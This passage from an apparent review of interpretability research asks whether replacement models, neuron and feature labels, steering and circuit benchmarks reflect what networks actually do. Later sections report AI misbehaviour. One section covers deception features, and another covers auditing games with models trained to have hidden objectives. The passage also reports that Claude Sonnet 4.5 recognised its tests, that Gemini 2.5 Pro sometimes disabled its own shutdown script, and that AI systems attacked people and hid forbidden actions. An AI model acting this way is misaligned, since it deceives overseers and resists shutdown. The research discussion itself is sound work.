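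Training the same transcoder twice is a stricter test, because size cannot explain the differences. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. About 9,800 of the features in a 32,000-feature transcoder had a close counterpart in the other run, but with a million features only about 22,000 did, or roughly 2%. In most of the sizes they tried, more than half of the repeated features were near-copies of single neurons in the original MLP.

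Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The near-copies of neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Olah had warned against expecting a perfect match, because small responses may partly reflect unrelated concepts that share neurons. That could explain why a good transcoder scores well below 1, but it is unlikely to explain a score of 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test these features with full-sized interventions, so some of them may predict larger changes better.

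The other features may still be useful. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase. In 75.6% of cases the phrase appeared where that feature was most active, compared with almost none for single neurons. They are unsure whether the network itself represents these phrases as units.

They also built a replacement from the network's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and training a linear correction to their combined output. It predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore has little effect on what the model writes, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the replacement works like the original.

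### Studying neurons directly

A finding about a neuron applies directly to the original network because the neuron is part of it. Researchers turned to replacement models because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

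Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this diagnosis was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, was one of the researchers who first presented the main example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with a modified architecture and the same size and training data. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

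Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one job that grew an offshoot, but a stricter observer could count two.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), has more direct causal evidence. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each run, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A language model that had read a description of a neuron could also judge with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers ablated neurons and replaced their strong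 activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Even if every neuron is readable, a researcher still has to decide which ones make up a mechanism.

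Goodfire's results may depend on the model it studied as well as on its choice of documents. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models must keep on a token if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept in Qwen. The number of neurons needed per token nevertheless rose about twentyfold, so explaining a single prediction means accounting for far more neurons in larger models.

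Setting weak activations to zero also produces a replacement model, but by deletion instead of training. A 2.9% rise in average error doesn't rule out large changes on a few tokens, so a circuit found in the reduced network also needs to be checked in the full one. Neurons are actual units of the network, but a simplified account built from them may still not match what the network does.

### What a check on the original network adds

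An untested attribution graph in some ways has weaker support than a LIME formula. LIME can fit the network's scores poorly, and its users can measure how poorly, whereas the local replacement model matches the network's output on its prompt however bad the transcoder is. The unassisted replacement's 50% agreement is more comparable to LIME's fit, because either could have been much lower. But neither figure measures what would happen inside the network if one step changed.

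Perturbing the original network supplies that information. Before the experiment on "36+59=", the graph implied that suppressing the features for 6 would disrupt the last digit but not the approximate size. Haiku might not have behaved that way, and no amount of agreement on unperturbed prompts would have revealed this. LIME can't be tested in the same way because it makes no predictions about internal steps, but its predictions about the input are just as testable. For example, hiding the cat's ears and running the network once would refute the coefficient of 0.5.

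A replacement model's prediction is supported when the original network responds to a change as predicted, provided it could have responded differently. Each such test supports only the prediction it checks. Links that nobody has tested this way are like LIME's coefficients, in that they are true of the replacement model and may or may not be true of the original network.

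## Whether interventions confirm the labels given to features

A researcher can show that a feature affects the original network as predicted and still describe it in the wrong words. Ablating a feature may change an answer exactly as an attribution graph implied, whether the right label for it is "French places", "Europe" or "place names". Premise 5 therefore also requires tests of the labels. Someone who labels a feature "French places" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own experiment:

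| Claim | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The feature is active when the text mentions a French place | Measure its activation on new sentences with and without French places |
| Changing the feature changes what the model writes | Amplify or ablate it and compare the outputs |
| The model uses the feature to keep track of French places | Swap its value between sentences, and check that answers which depend on the country change to match while other answers stay the same |

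Hu and colleagues explain why evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A network's activations may contain information that later layers never use, so a feature can be active on the right inputs without affecting anything. They also distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden silence disturbs other regions that receive signals from this one, so the first experiment alone would be misleading about what the region does. To identify a role, they recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

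### How researchers score automatic labels

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label, so language models usually do it:

1. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and collect passages where the feature is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model reads the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other passages.
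4. The description's score is the agreement between these predictions and the real activations.

In a version called fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judging model decides whether the feature is active on those words. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

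Nobody changes the feature at any of these steps, so the score is correlational evidence. A unit that has no effect on later layers could still get a perfect score for the label "French places". Conversely, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

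A high score may not even establish that the label fits the inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron labelled "years 2000 and 2001" that is active on "2000" but not on "2001". An early labelling project scored each label on ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random passages includes it and so shows the mistake is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

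### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied to automatic labels the kind of randomisation test that Guided Backpropagation had failed. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in five versions:

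- the trained model
- the same model with random values for all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the learned ones
- a similar model that kept the learned vectors for individual words
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and only the control's labels scored no better than guessing. For the largest model, Heap and colleagues list 16 features from each version with their fuzzing scores. The scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for each of the two versions with re-randomised weights, and 0.49 for the control.

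The features themselves differed. In the random networks, most were active on a single word or word fragment, such as one that responded to "vegetables" and scored 0.96. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate labels. The random networks' features did not become more varied in later layers. A random network's features can score so well because information about individual words survives its layers, as it did for the probes of BERT, and an autoencoder can recover it. The label "vegetables" correctly describes the feature's inputs, although the network has learned nothing about vegetables.

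Some high-scoring labels look wrong even as descriptions of inputs. A feature of one random network got the label "polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946, but the five passages printed for it are all marked at the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". The label may fit other passages better.

Heap and colleagues object to the average score because it does not reflect the difference in variety that they found by other means. They do not conclude that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

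In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a causal test did no better than label scores at separating learned features from random ones. The paper compared fully trained autoencoders for trained models with autoencoders that had parts fixed at random values or kept close to those values. The labels of the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. In the causal test, which measured whether researchers can use features to make precise edits to a model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

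This is a less strict control than a random network, because the rest of each autoencoder still learns from a trained model. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with some meaningful direction. Still, the result means a successful edit does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own units.

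### Neuron labels under observation and intervention

Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, sampling 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose labels had scored best. For the observational test, they used another language model to write sentences containing things that each label covers, and searched ordinary text for words that activated the neuron. Neurons activated on only 64% of the things their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the things that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels' original scores did not predict their accuracy on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

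For the intervention, they used tasks whose answer depends on the labelled concept. If a neuron represents years, then copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Other tasks involved unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, Huang and colleagues swapped groups of them, chosen in three ways:

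| How they chose the neurons | Effect of the swaps |
|---|---|
| By GPT-4's labels and scores | About the same as random choice, except somewhat better for numbers |
| At random | Baseline |
| By measuring which neurons were active on the relevant words and inactive on others | Much stronger than either |

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest measured correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlation was therefore a good predictor of which neurons mattered, but that information was lost when GPT-4 described the activations in words. Swapping a single neuron never produced the predicted change in an answer. This doesn't refute every label, because a neuron may contribute a little to representing years without determining the answer alone. But using the labels to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

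### Steering as a test of labels

More recent work scores labels by steering, which means amplifying a feature while the model writes and examining the text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a judging model a label and three sets of texts, one written with the labelled feature amplified and two with other, randomly chosen features amplified. The label passed if the judge matched it to the right set, so guessing would pass a third of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, ordinary labels passed 49.2% of the time, and labels based on the words whose scores rose or fell most under steering passed 54.9%.

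An accurate account of a feature may need both an input-based label, which describes what activates it, and an output-based label, which describes what amplifying it does. For example, one feature is active on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes the idea of war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would convey alone. The two labels were similar for only 41 of 100 features whose labels had both passed their tests.

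Stronger labelling models improve input scores more than output scores. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared labels for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The output score comes from the steering test above. The input score is the share of labels for which sentences written to fit the label activate the feature more than neutral sentences do.

| Labels written by | Input score (two layers) | Output score (two layers) |
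|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7%, 70.3% | 62.7%, 57.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.0%, 86.3% | 63.3%, 64.0% |
| SAEExplainer | 77.3%, 84.3% | 71.0%, 72.3% |

He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer to favor labels from which another model could write text that activates the feature. This training rewards only accuracy about inputs, but output scores also improved. One possible reason is that SAEExplainer receives the feature as a direction added to its own activations, which is a form of steering. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses steering explicitly to label visual features. Researchers add a feature while a model processes a blank white image, and use the model's description of the image as the label.

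A label can also fail a steering test because the researcher predicted the wrong effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect words in the text, from output features, which promote words in the answer. Few features score highly as both. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the last word had been "primary". A test that counted how often the model writes "primary" would reject the correct label. By contrast, moderately amplifying a "hair" feature in layer 22 produces fluent sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues made steering two to three times more effective by discarding features with little effect on the output.

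Steering experiments also need a control, because amplifying almost any active feature changes something. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), researchers selected features for their association with a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and steered each one at three strengths. The effect grew with every increase in strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features. An effect that grows with steering strength is therefore weak evidence for a label unless random features show the same pattern much less often.

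### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose amplifying a feature labelled "deception" raises the share of a model's answers that are deceptive from 10% to 40%. The feature is causally relevant to deceptive answers, but it may not represent deception. A feature for fiction or role play could have the same effect, since a model playing a swindler will produce false statements. A feature for secrecy could make the model omit facts, and a large enough disturbance of any kind could impair its recall of them. The steering test with three sets of texts would not help distinguish these possibilities, because the label "deception" would probably fit a swindler's lines better than texts steered by two random features.

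This ambiguity affects published studies. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as deceptive if the model fails to reveal a secret key. The researchers raised or lowered individual features by five times their original activation and labeled 112 of them deception features because the change flipped the answer between deceptive and non-deceptive. But keeping a key secret can be ordinary discretion, so the test shows only that these features affect whether the model reveals the key.

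Two studies of Llama 3.3 70B got different results with what is probably the same feature, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), it was one of six features that the researchers describe as related to deception and role play. The model scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark when they suppressed such features and 0.20 when they amplified them. Suppressing them also made the model claim to be conscious almost every time under certain prompts. This could mean that its usual denials are insincere, but only if the features represent deception rather than role play. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), the model played a game in which it had a reason to lie about its secret role. It kept lying whether researchers turned the feature fully down or fully up, and suppressing other features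 with similar labels did not stop it either.

Other components may have compensated in the game, or the feature may detect text about deception without helping the model to deceive. To tell deception from role play, researchers need cases where one occurs without the other:

| Intervention | Expected if the feature represents deception | Expected if it represents role play |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress it while the model, speaking as itself, hides a defect to make a sale | The model admits the defect | The model still hides it |
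| Suppress it while the model plays an honest sea captain | The model stays in character | The model drops the character |
| Copy its value from the honest captain's lines into the dishonest sale | The model admits the defect | The model still hides it, perhaps in character |
| Amplify it while holding later role-play features at their normal values | Deceptive answers still increase | The increase shrinks or disappears |

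The last intervention is only as reliable as the labels of the role-play features. A feature for secrecy should affect whether the model withholds facts, but not whether it invents them, so testing for secrecy requires separating omission from fabrication. To rule out forgetting, researchers can check that the model still gives the true answer when it has no reason to deceive. All these experiments should also include random features, amplified or suppressed by the same amount, as controls.

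*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) includes several of these comparisons. It separates omission from fabrication, and instructed deception from deception that the prompt only gives the model a reason for. It also steers along random directions. But without steering, the model rarely fabricated anything unless told to, so there were few cases of uninstructed fabrication, which matter most for the label. Another limitation is that a model may treat any invented scenario, including the dishonest sale, as role play.

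### What an intervention adds to a label

Someone who sees bright pixels on a bird in a saliency heatmap and labels them "plumage" can cover the bird and run the classifier again. This removes the bird's plumage, outline and beak together, so it tests whether that location matters but not whether the label is right. Carefully editing the photograph would be a better test, but the heatmap does not provide a variable that stands for plumage. A labelled feature does, so researchers can leave the input unchanged, change only the feature, and see whether the output changes as it would if the plumage were different. If it does, and answers about the bird's shape stay the same, the result supports the label, which could easily have failed this test.

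Researchers still have to decide which rival labels to test and what their own label covers. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. They also ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Researchers must settle that before they can treat any activation as evidence for or against the label. In most steering tests, a language model makes these decisions when it judges whether a text fits the label. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more precise language, such as a programming language. That would work for punctuation, but people disagree about whether bluffing in a game is deception, and whoever wrote the program would have to choose whether to count it.

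## Verification against known answers and practical results

The tests so far compare an explanation with a network that nobody fully understands, so even an explanation that passes can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can get outside evidence by building a network whose mechanism they already know and seeing whether a method finds it. They can also use an explanation to do something practical, such as change a fact that a model has stored, and see whether it works.

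### Cues planted in the training data

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, altered a set of photographs so that every dog appeared against a bamboo forest and every bird against the sky. A classifier trained on these photographs can tell dogs from birds by the background alone. The saliency maps in the study revealed this reliance on the background, but they were less useful for finding mislabelled training images.

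A saliency map may contain evidence of a defect without helping people find it. In the same study, participants acted as quality testers who decided whether dog-breed classifiers, some of them deliberately defective, were ready to sell. The testers saw saliency maps alongside the classifiers' answers, but they relied mainly on the answers and failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps.

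The background experiment was also generous to the maps, because the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with a planted cue, such as a tag or a background blur, and confirmed that the networks relied on it. They then asked what a user would learn in three situations:

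1. The user suspects the tag and has images that contain it. Does the map mark the tag?
2. The user has only ordinary images. Do the defective network's maps look different from a sound network's?
3. The user has images with the tag, but the network ignores it. Does the map leave the tag unmarked?

The second situation is the usual one in practice, and the maps did little to reveal the problem there. Blur was especially hard to detect, perhaps because it has no outline. The maps also failed in the third situation, where they marked cues that the network did not use. Explanations based on concepts in the network's internal activations, which the study also tested, were unreliable too.

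Saliency maps can sometimes expose a cue nobody suspected, as they did with the source tag in Lapuschkin's horse photographs, but many images in that collection had the tag.

### Algorithms planted in the weights

For language models, researchers can plant a whole algorithm. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Take the program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The compiled network does this in two steps:

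1. An MLP layer writes 1 at each position that holds an "x" and 0 at every other position.
2. An attention head averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one.

On "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An occlusion map of the last output would correctly give each "x" a score of 1/4, because replacing either one with another letter lowers the output from 1/2 to 1/4. But the map would not show that an MLP layer marks the letters and an attention head averages them. A circuit method tries to identify these steps, and its answer can be checked against the program.

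Compiled networks are unusually tidy because the compiler gives each variable its own directions in the activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic by using gradient descent to train networks to implement circuits specified in advance. The training objective favored networks in which swapping an internal activation had the effect that a chosen algorithm predicts, and it penalized effects on the output from components outside the intended circuit.

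Training a network to implement a chosen algorithm gives a known answer about which components matter. It is less certain that only the chosen algorithm fits those components, because the training rewards the network for passing interchange interventions, and two rival algorithms passed all of those in the small XOR network.

### What the benchmark found about circuits

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on one planted circuit and on four ordinary language models. The planted circuit, built following InterpBench, finds indirect objects. A method's score on it is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

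Nobody has an answer sheet for the ordinary models. There, Mueller and colleagues measure how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full model's as the circuit grows. Let $C_k$ be the circuit a method proposes when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections, and let $f(C_k)$ be its faithfulness, scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The distance from the model is

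$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

and lower is better. The benchmark also reports the area under $f$ itself, which is the insertion test from saliency research with connections in place of pixels.

The table gives some of the results for the indirect-object task. "Counterfactual" means that the replacement activations came from a contrasting prompt.

| How the method scores connections | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
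|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients on the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients on the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Similarity between what one component writes and the next reads (not causal) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

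Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients on the inputs, which uses a formula from the saliency literature, found circuits best on average across the benchmark. It did better than exact patching, the causal measurement it was meant to approximate. Exact patching was slightly better on GPT-2 small, but it did badly on Qwen and worse than random scores on the planted circuit.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's score of 0.28 on the planted circuit. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Neither reason fully explains the score. Using too few examples should add noise and pull the score towards 0.5, not below it, and the gradient methods did well even though they also score each connection separately.

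The benchmark still uses interventions, not gradients, to judge circuits. Every score for the ordinary models comes from ablating connections and observing the output. However, the results show that researchers can propose circuits without running causal experiments.

### Whether success on planted circuits carries over

The planted circuit was not a reliable guide to how well methods did on ordinary models. The similarity method, which uses no intervention or gradient, tied with Integrated Gradients on the inputs at 0.71 on the planted circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen. Exact patching was worst on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2 small. The two kinds of score measure different things, and there was only one planted circuit, on which random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences between planted-circuit scores mean little. But these two reversals are large,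 and the disagreement between GPT-2 and Qwen shows that results may not carry over even from one ordinary model to another.

Shi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since only their synthetic circuits passed every test. A method that fails on a planted circuit has a fault that needs explaining, but success shows only that the method can find mechanisms at least as tidy as the planted one, and nobody knows how tidy a large model's mechanisms are.

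Some researchers test a method on a model where the correct answer is known before applying it to one where it isn't. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study weights that link unrelated features only because the features share limited space. In an earlier toy model with a planted circuit, a weight's effect on the network's error had predicted whether it belonged to the circuit. They then trained a one-layer transformer on text. The correct weights for this model weren't known, so they scored each weight by how much it changed the output and whether the change helped.

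### Finding a variable inside a model

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable. In 17 + 25, for example, the units add up to 12, so a person carries 1. If a model does the same, some part of its activations should represent the carry. Mueller and colleagues copy the part that a method identifies as the carry from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, into the run on 17 + 25. If the method has found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

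On grade-school science questions, the variable was the position of the right answer among four choices. The figures are interchange-intervention accuracies, averaged over layers:

| How the method represents the activations | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions fitted by distributed alignment search | 76% | 74% |
| Single entries of the activation, untransformed | 63% | 69% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54% | 55% |

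Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. They use "neurons" to mean the entries of any activation, here in the residual stream, so the result doesn't directly concern the MLP neurons that Goodfire studied. But it does count against the belief that autoencoders recover the variables a network uses. The researchers in this test already knew which variable they wanted, and an autoencoder may be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

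The carry in addition was harder to find. Distributed alignment search scored 35% at its best layer in Gemma and 65% in Llama. A low score could mean that the search failed or that the models do not carry. Haiku seemed to calculate the last digit of a sum and its approximate size along separate paths, and Gemma and Llama may do something similar. Because it is not known how they add, the benchmark results cannot show which explanation is right.

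A later competition on the same benchmark produced higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped find circuits, and that non-linear transformations of the activations substantially improved the search for variables. The second result calls for caution, because non-linear maps also gave perfect scores on language models with random weights. The benchmark partly guards against this with a hidden test set for indirect objects, which uses names that the methods did not see in training. Running the winning entries on networks with random weights would be a further check.

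### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching for finding where a language model stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris". Next they restored the original activations at one place and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" returned. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, had a strong effect. When they then changed the weights of a single MLP layer in that region, the model gave a new answer, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

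Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing many facts at different layers and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. Some layers were better to edit than others, but tracing did not identify them. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success well, and adding the tracing effect for that fact improved the prediction by almost nothing. Edits often worked at layers where the tracing effect was small.

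On one reading, the tracing was wrong. Adding noise puts the network in an abnormal state, and restoring an activation may bring back the answer at a place the fact only passes through on its way to the output. On the other reading, tracing and editing answer different questions. Suppose layer 5 retrieves the capital of France and adds 4 to the score of "Paris", and no other layer affects the score of either "Paris" or "Rome". Changing layer 9 to add 10 to the score of "Rome" whenever the text is about France would make the model answer "Rome", even though layer 9 never held the fact.

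In one variant of the editing task, Hase and colleagues left the noise in place and edited the weights to restore the correct answer, which is closer to what tracing does. The tracing effect was now somewhat related to editing success, as the second reading predicts, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. The second reading is probably right about why edits work in so many places, but it removes the main practical evidence for the claim that tracing finds where a fact is stored.

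Bilodeau's loan applicant had a similar problem with saliency. In both cases, someone used the answer to one causal question as if it answered another.

### Auditing games

An auditing game tests an explanation in a more open-ended way. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other groups try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that described odd biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes of every kind if they included chocolate. They also trained the model to do whatever reward models would rate highly according to those documents.

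Three of four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. This shows that greater access helps, but not that interpretability in particular does, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues praise the game but point out that some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious documents, which they doubt would work in a real case.

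Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their tool uses two language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards them together for an accurate reconstruction. In an automated version of the game, AI agents with this tool beat agents that had only the baseline methods, and they could succeed without the training data.

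This training does not intervene on the network under study or reward text for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other means, such as varying the prompt. The tool automates labelling, and it belongs on the association rung of Pearl's ladder. It can help an investigator find the right answer, which the investigator can then confirm in the model's behaviour. A method can therefore meet a standard of practical success without being causal.

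### Which standard should govern

Turner and colleagues describe the ambitious hope of reading a network as people read a computer program. Someone who shares this hope will care most about whether an explanation gives the true mechanism, and will count a useful but false explanation as a failure. Sharkey and colleagues are less strict, defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A successful edit could count as understanding by that definition, but Hase's results show why it shouldn't count as evidence of where a fact is stored.

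Researchers can check an explanation directly against the true mechanism only in planted circuits, and by that standard the evidence for a difference in kind is mixed. Circuit methods produce claims about internal steps, while input maps don't. But of the methods in the table, a gradient method recovered the planted steps best.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues propose judging research by a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards making advanced AI safe. Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour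 rose to about 8%. The result was useful whether or not anyone knew the full mechanism. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it may have caused some of the misbehaviour directly, though they doubt that it did.

They also say they spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and learned much more from tasks than from improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

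On the dispute with saliency, they no longer see "some inherent rigour that comes from working with internals". When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. This causal intervention on the input settled the question with less work than tracing a circuit would have taken.

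Nanda and colleagues recognise that the pragmatic standard also has a weakness. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a poor benchmark and miss real deception. They are also wary of toy models, very small language models and artificial test cases, because results there may reflect quirks that do not generalise. This concern applies to most planted circuits and to the auditing game, which also relies on an artificial case. But their standard does not exclude understanding, because a proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and checking the prediction.

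A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the two goals cannot be pursued together in practice. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, only work that improves the score will survive. The post says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a passage and the tool may invent the thoughts it reports. The concern about invented thoughts is fair, but the tool's success in the auditing game is hard to reconcile with the claim that it fails in practice.

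Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its original aim of fully understanding a network by breaking it into parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its output may reveal less about its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators need to find out why AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

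In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as separate research orientations and consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for safety. The investigations that Lindsey describes do not fully match either programme. Suppose a model attacks a company's server, and investigators want to know whether it believed it was in a test. Steering the model until the attacks stop would be a practical success, but it could work for several reasons, so it would not show whether the model had that belief. The investigators need the true cause of one action on one occasion, rather than a mechanism that holds for every input, which is the goal of the ambitious programme. Saliency maps were meant to provide this kind of local explanation.
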